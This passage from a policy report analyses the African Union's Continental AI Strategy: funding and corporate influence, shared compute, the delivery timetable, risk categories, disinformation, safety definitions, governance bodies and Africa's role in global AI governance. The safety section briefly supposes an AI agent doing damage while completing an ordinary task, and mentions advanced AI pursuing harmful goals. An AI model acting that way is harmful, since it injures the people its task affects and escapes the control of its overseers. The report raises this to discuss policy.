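The best argument for relying on African money is that funders gain influence. Pan African Review reports that Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the drafting of Nigeria's national AI strategy. This gave the companies access before Nigeria had settled its approach, though it doesn't prove that they got the policies they wanted. Pan African Review also says that lobbying in 2025 led Brazil's government to weaken its AI bill, and argues that African countries are at greater risk of corporate influence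 than Brazil because their regulatory capacity is limited. An analysis published by the Social Science Research Council warns that outside interests could repeat old patterns of resource extraction and dependency.

But much of Africa's AI work already depends on foreign support. The strategy's survey lists a research programme and an observatory on responsible AI, both supported by Canadian and Swedish development agencies, and a German programme for training and advice. Without such money, the AU would have less to build on. African governments also have to pay for teachers, clinics and power lines, some of which AI depends on.

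African funding would not guarantee control either. A government could pay for its own data centre and still rely on foreign processors, software and engineers. Where the money comes from may therefore matter less than the terms of the deal, such as whether a ministry can move its data to another supplier and who owns a model trained on public records. It would make sense to spend scarce African money first on data, public institutions and skilled staff, which are hard to replace, and to rent computing power under contracts that allow a change of supplier. The strategy does not set such priorities.

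### Sharing resources

Most African countries would struggle to pay for the whole chain alone, and the AU hopes cooperation will reduce the cost. It wants countries to share data, expertise, storage and computing platforms. It also proposes funded joint research programmes, an online platform for exchanging knowledge, and easier movement for people with AI skills. Freer movement could keep some specialists in Africa, though it might also draw them from poorer countries to the few with large technology industries.

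Shared compute is one of the AU's main reasons for cooperation, but none of the strategy's actions would create a shared facility. The strategy does not specify which country would host a regional supercomputer, who would pay for its electricity, or how researchers from other countries would get time on it.

African governments went somewhat further at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, where delegates signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence on 4 April 2025. The declaration includes a framework for African open datasets and open AI models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed Africa Declaration*. A second Digital Policy Alert entry also lists provisions on cross-border data flows and a continent-wide platform for sharing policy tools. The declaration calls for an Africa AI Fund of $60 billion, almost 2% of the continent's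 combined GDP, from public, private and philanthropic sources. This is much more definite than the unspecified fund in the AU strategy.

Almost every AU member state signed the declaration, as did the AU itself. The declaration also backs an African AI Scientific Panel, with experts from Africa and the diaspora, to promote research on AI's risks, opportunities and economic effects. Yilma and Wodajo see little new in this, because the Global Digital Compact already provides for an international panel with a similar role. An African panel could still be useful if it concentrated on questions that a global one might neglect, such as AI's effect on African jobs.

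The AU Commission has also made its own agreements with outside partners. On 17 February 2026, it signed a memorandum of understanding with Google to advance AI and digital transformation across the continent, as the African Union (2026) announced. Such memorandums usually create few or no legal duties. The text published by TechAfrica News (2026) presents the agreement as "moving beyond mere technology adoption" towards "sovereign digital capacity". In the strategy, by contrast, sovereignty depends on African investment. A partnership with an American company might support sovereignty by training African engineers, or undermine it by making governments dependent on one supplier.

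TechTrendsKE's *The African Union Turns to Google on AI as Global Investment Accelerates* argues that African governments would have more bargaining power if the Commission harmonised procurement standards, required systems to work together and insisted on data protection than if each government negotiated alone. This is a stronger case for AU involvement than most of the strategy's proposals for forums and workshops, because a company has more reason to accept conditions that apply across a large market. There is no public sign of similar agreements between the AU and OpenAI, Microsoft or Anthropic.

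Other partnerships are more general. At a summit in Angola in November 2025, the AU and the European Union pledged to promote responsible AI and narrow the digital divide, according to *AI with Integrity, insights from the AU-EU Summit* (Kwinika, 2025). Within Africa, the Commission and Nigeria have agreed to speed up the AU's wider digital strategy, as ITPulse's *AU and Nigeria deepen ties to scale Africa's digital infrastructure* (2026) reports.

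### Timetable and delivery so far

The strategy has two phases. The first, in 2025 and 2026, covers governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising, training and the preparation of toolkits and proposals. The AU will review progress in 2027 and begin the second phase, which covers "core projects", in 2028. That leaves at most three years for the projects, which the strategy does not identify. A data centre that a government approved in 2028 might barely be running by 2030.

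The first phase ends in December 2026, and the AU does not appear to have published the five-year implementation plan that should have guided it. In May 2024, KICTANet's *Validation of the AU, AI continental strategy, May 9-10 2024* (2024), a mailing-list post, told participants that the plan would be filled in before ministers met in June. The final strategy instead instructed the Commission to develop one. Yet a later African Union press release described the strategy as "complemented by a five-year Implementation Plan", and a release carried by Future Media News (2025) the following April referred to the support that countries were receiving through it. The Commission may have an internal version, but governments and researchers cannot use it until it is published.

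It is also unclear whether the strategy's regional fund or the larger one proposed in Kigali has raised any money.

The African AI readiness index is further along, although the UN Economic Commission for Africa is leading the work. The AU promised an index to track how well countries are carrying out their national strategies, and the African Union entry in the OECD's policy database still listed it as planned in May 2026. According to PARIS21's *African AI Readiness and Maturity Data Stories*, the UN commission planned to test its assessments in late 2026 and publish the first edition in the first half of 2027, with support from the AU Commission and the African Development Bank. The index would cover infrastructure, data, governance and skills, and is meant to help countries learn from each other, not just to rank them. MyJoyOnline's *African AI Governance Index launches first continental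 AI intelligence platform* reports that a foundation has launched a separate tracker of AI policy and infrastructure.

Even if the UN commission keeps to its schedule, the index will come out in the same year as the AU's review. It will show where countries stand in 2027, but without an earlier edition, reviewers can't use it to measure change since 2025. The monitoring chapter also assigns regional observatories to collect data "based on targets of the continental AI strategy", but the strategy has no numerical targets for compute, skills or investment. The review could set some for 2030.

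## Which risks does it name, and how would it govern AI?

The African Union sorts the risks of AI into four groups: environmental risks, system-level risks, structural risks and risks to African values. It wants each government to manage them mainly through its own laws and institutions, while the AU provides advice, model rules and a few continental bodies.

### The four groups of risk

**Environmental risks** include carbon emissions, electronic waste, and AI's use of electricity and water. Only 11 African countries have a law or policy on electronic waste, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025).

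The **system-level risks** are bias and loss of privacy. For example, a credit-scoring system that learns from bank records might reject a market trader who has repaid informal loans for years. The AU is most concerned about the privacy of children, women and girls, whom online criminals already target.

**Structural risks** affect who gains and who loses from AI. They include job losses, wider gaps between men and women, unequal access to AI, and the use of creative work without permission. For example, Segun and colleagues report that a chatbot at the African telecoms company MTN has already affected the number of call-centre staff.

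**Risks to African values** include disinformation, foreign influence, unlawful surveillance and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories that worsened ethnic tensions. A foreign company might train a model on traditional medical knowledge and sell the results without crediting the community that developed that knowledge.

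*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes that the groups reflect the harms AI could do to African societies. The harms are not ranked, and the groups match the strategy's remedies poorly. The chapter on risk has only two parts, one on inclusion and one on safety and security. A plan to study job losses is in the section on skills, and copyright appears in a list of existing laws. The main remedy for environmental harm is the call for "green" data centres.

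The AU also argues that Africa's cultural heritage is less vulnerable to misuse by AI because so little of it is digital, yet it wants to digitise African languages so that AI can work in them. Each new collection of recordings would help local developers but also give foreign companies more material to take. The strategy does not explain how to prevent foreign companies from taking it.

### Disinformation and media literacy

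The AU's main answer to disinformation is media and information literacy, the ability to find, analyse and judge information. The strategy lists this under capabilities, alongside skills and data. Schools would teach it from primary level, officials would take courses, and campaigns would warn people against accidentally spreading false content. UNESCO supplies much of the material and was helping the AU prepare a regional framework.

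This approach leaves most of the checking to the person who receives a message. A careful reader can look up a suspicious claim, but a short audio clip of a cloned voice gives few clues that it is fake and may reach thousands of people before anyone checks it. Segun and colleagues therefore propose an early warning system that would look for deepfakes and coordinated campaigns as they spread. They want benchmarks for it in more than 25 African languages because existing monitoring is weak in languages such as Swahili and Oromo.

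The AU also recommends a legal framework for digital platforms, although none of the actions in that section would produce one. Governments could misuse such a law to silence critics. Segun and colleagues report that in 2022 Nigeria's government asked Twitter for access that would let it delete posts it considered inappropriate or anti-government. The governance chapter offers some protection because it calls for social media rules to follow international standards.

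### Safety and security

The strategy defines safe and secure AI as meaning that "non-authorised and maleficent actors" cannot access a system, that no data breaches occur, and that operators quickly find and contain any that do. This definition mostly covers security. Segun and colleagues define AI safety more broadly, as preventing any unintended harm, including harm from technical failures. For example, a diagnostic tool that hackers cannot reach may still misread scans, and an AI agent may do damage while trying to complete an ordinary task.

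The threats that the African Union lists go further than its definition. It takes three kinds from a British government paper on generative AI:

- digital threats, such as cyberattacks, fraud and images of child sexual abuse
- political threats, mainly fake media that weaken trust in government
- physical threats, as AI enters critical infrastructure and military systems

The strategy also lists autonomous weapons and accidental escalation as risks. If one country's AI wrongly predicts an attack, that country's army may prepare to fight, and a rival may respond by preparing too. The AI in this example fails without an intruder, so the strategy does cover some failures of AI itself.

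The Continental AI Strategy contains almost nothing about humans losing control of advanced AI. It mentions "existential risks" only in a recommendation that the AU Commission lead Africa's participation in global debates on the subject. It separately calls for "innovative and agile" government rules on the safety of advanced systems, but doesn't suggest what developers should have to do.

Segun and colleagues call the strategy a big step forward but find little emphasis on technical safety measures, such as tools to detect misinformation. They cite *The AU Continental AI Strategy: Concrete Safety Proposals or High-tech Hype?*, a September 2024 assessment by G. Chege for the ILINA Program, an African research group. The criticism is fair, because the strategy's actions on safety would produce risk analyses, training, better cybersecurity and an annual conference, but no required tests for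 AI models. The closest it comes to testing is a proposal in the governance chapter to reward people who find flaws in AI systems.

Iluobe and Selvan rate safety in the AU's strategy as "Med-High", level with Kenya and Rwanda and behind only Nigeria and Morocco. The rating measures how prominent safety concerns are, so a document can score well by listing many dangers. Their larger criticism is that African governments concentrate on near-term problems such as disinformation and bias, and pay little attention to the concentration of power in a few companies, dependence on foreign technology, or advanced AI that pursues harmful goals. The AU strategy does discuss dependence at length, but it contains little about the other two.

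### Should present harms come first?

Some argue that developing countries have more urgent concerns. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue", because most developing countries lack the means to build, govern and benefit from it. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu as saying that Africa should not even discuss AI while it lacks electricity. African governments have little control over how the leading companies train their models, since the continent produces less than 0.5% of the world's machine-learning and large language models.

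Iluobe and Selvan reply that countries should not wait until they are richer to address safety, because disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already happening, and today's choices of infrastructure and standards will be hard to reverse. They also argue that large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as priorities.

Putting present harms first is a reasonable way to divide a small budget, but it does not justify neglecting safety tests. A health ministry needs to know whether a chatbot gives safe advice in Hausa, whatever it thinks about existential risk. Research that Iluobe and Selvan cite found that tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions.

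Few African countries could do such testing when the AU adopted its strategy. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which Segun and colleagues use, found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. Its data come from 2021 to 2023, before the AU adopted its strategy, so they don't measure the strategy's effects. In 2025, Africa still had no dedicated AI safety institute, and a shortage of compute made it hard for African researchers to evaluate the most advanced models.

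### How governance would work

The governance chapter describes five activities, which fit together as a sequence. A system that scores loan applicants can illustrate them.

First, a government applies its existing laws and amends them where necessary. Data protection law could limit which records the lender uses, and consumer law could forbid misleading terms. Most African countries already have some relevant laws. Segun and colleagues count 36 with data protection laws and 39 with cybersecurity or cybercrime laws. Akana and King'ori expect data protection law to play a key role in regulating AI under the strategy.

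The government then looks for gaps. The AU's examples are protection for gig workers, standards for public purchases of AI, and approval of AI as a medical device. In lending, rejected applicants might have no right to an explanation.

Third, it writes a national AI strategy after an open public consultation. The strategy should explain where AI can support existing priorities, such as credit for small farms.

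The fourth step is to assess how the system affects people. The AU recommends tools such as UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, which helps project teams examine a system's possible effects, and suggests consulting the affected communities. Assessors could compare how often the lender refuses women and men, before and after the launch.

Finally, governments and other funders would pay for African-led research into new risks and into whether the rules work. The AU suggests funding fellowships and research chairs.

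The sequence is sensible, but the strategy doesn't explain which uses of AI are dangerous. Regulators would need to know this to apply the "risk-based" regulation it calls for, in which more dangerous uses face stricter rules. The four groups of risk don't help them decide, because a loan-scoring system and a film recommendation service could both raise concerns about bias and privacy. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which draws on a March 2026 workshop with officials from 12 African countries, gives health care, justice and biometric identification as examples of high-impact uses. In finance, *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (2026) finds no continental standard for what an evaluation must include before a company launches an AI tool.

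### The proposed bodies and tools

The AU's most ambitious proposal is an independent regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. But the companies that build the largest models are mostly in the United States and China and would have no duty to apply. Few African groups have enough compute to build such systems. The strategy also sets no size threshold and no penalty for ignoring the board. African governments could give the board some power by agreeing to buy only systems it had reviewed.

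A separate advisory board would do research and give governments technical help. It is scheduled to be created in 2025 or 2026. It is unclear whether the AU has set up either board.

The evidence of progress is firmer for the expert group on peace and security. Segun and colleagues report that the AU has appointed an advisory group on AI's effects on peace, security and governance, which the chairperson of the AU Commission mentioned in March 2025. Progress on the annual conference on AI safety and security seems to have been slower. In 2025, Segun and colleagues were still urging the AU to create a permanent forum of this kind, with a mandate of at least ten years. The African Union's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Prosperity and Collaboration* announced a dialogue for February 2026, but it is part of a series on AI in general.

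Public registers would be more useful to ordinary people. They would list the AI systems in use in each country, the people they may affect, any incidents, and how to complain. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute finds that the strategy endorses transparency without enough detail on how to achieve it. The registers would partly address this criticism, but the strategy does not specify whether the police must list their systems. In Uganda, police said facial recognition had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists feared for human rights. A register that left out facial recognition would omit some of the systems that citizens most need to know about.

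Regulatory sandboxes would help officials learn about a product before they write permanent rules. The OECD reports that Senegal has included a sandbox in its start-up policy but has not yet opened it.

The AU also wants to help countries create independent institutions that oversee AI, enforce standards and give people redress. These institutions would probably matter more than either continental board, because they could have legal powers.

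### National strategies and laws

In July 2024, the African Union counted six members with stand-alone AI strategies: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. In April 2026, the OECD listed 17 countries, less than a third of the AU's members, although it also recorded Lesotho's strategy as still in development.

Fewer countries have adopted a first strategy since the AU acted than the increase from six to 17 suggests. The OECD dates the strategies of Ghana, Tunisia and Zimbabwe to 2023 or earlier, but the AU left all three off its list. By the OECD's dates, only five countries adopted a first strategy after 2024: Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya and Nigeria. Some might have done so without the AU, since the OECD says African AI policy began to accelerate in 2020.

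The number of binding AI laws is harder to establish, and the OECD does not give a figure. Its selection of national initiatives includes data protection laws in several countries, but the only entries for AI governance are a framework in Egypt and ethics guidelines in Rwanda. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* summarises a roundtable on safe AI whose participants said that African countries need actual policies as well as strategies.

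### Borrowed rules and weak enforcement

CIPIT's *AI Governance Landscape in the East African Region* observes that Africa has long consumed both foreign technologies and the governance structures that come with them. The AU's model partly continues this pattern. The AU cites foreign laws as best practice, and it takes its main assessment tool from UNESCO and its list of security threats from Britain. Borrowing does little harm if someone checks that the method works locally, which is one purpose of the proposed African-led research.

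Enforcement is a bigger problem. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* notes that nobody can require member states to set standards for evaluating AI, and that their national budgets set aside very little money for it. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) warns that without a binding common framework based on the AU strategy, African states will continue to negotiate individually with the dominant regulatory powers.

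The usual objection to a single rulebook is that African countries differ too much. The AU points to large differences in electricity, skills and data laws, and it promises tailored support and model laws that states can adapt. The OECD agrees that different conditions may lead to different kinds of regulation, and it argues that enforcing existing laws better is often more feasible than passing new AI laws. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* argues that regional frameworks need national commitments and strong state institutions to support them.

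These are good reasons to avoid a detailed continental code, but they do not rule out a short set of binding minimum rules. For example, all 55 states could require companies that sell AI to governments to disclose how they tested it and in which languages. A country could apply that rule without a supercomputer or a specialist AI regulator.

### An African voice in global governance

The AU wants Africa to help write international rules on AI but names several obstacles. Most meetings take place in rich countries, so travel is expensive. African officials often do not hear about relevant events, and some lack the technical knowledge to follow the discussions. Many of the African experts who do attend have moved abroad.

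The strategy's main remedy is a coordination mechanism led by the AU Commission, which would bring together member states, regional blocs and AU bodies to agree on positions before major events. The AU would also train diplomats, publish a calendar of events, encourage members to host some of them, and use its seat in the G20 group of large economies. Agreeing on common positions is harder than publishing a calendar or training diplomats, because a country that hopes to attract data centres may want different rules from one that mainly imports AI services.

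Research ICT Africa saw the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, as an important opportunity for African delegations if they arrived with a coordinated position. The meeting drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

African institutions prepared for it. Research ICT Africa published a special edition, *AI Futures*, to set out African questions. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* drew on consultations with experts across the continent. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Morocco's UN Envoy Calls for Inclusive Global AI Governance* that Morocco's UN ambassador, Omar Hilale, called for an inclusive global framework. It is unclear whether the AU presented a common position.

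The co-chairs' summary included themes close to the AU's priorities, such as narrowing global divides in AI and building capacity and infrastructure. This overlap is weak evidence of AU influence, because developing countries elsewhere wanted the same things. Spiniello sees the strategy as a way for African countries to coordinate before negotiations reach their final stages, but cautions that broad participation can still leave a few actors in control of infrastructure, agendas and concepts.

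African countries have become more visible since the Dialogue, though largely as individual states. That July, Africans received eight seats on a new AI for Good Global Commission, with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, as co-chair (Whitehead, 2026, *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*). In September, South Africa asked the UN General Assembly to commit to developing a global framework for AI (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Seeks UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework*).
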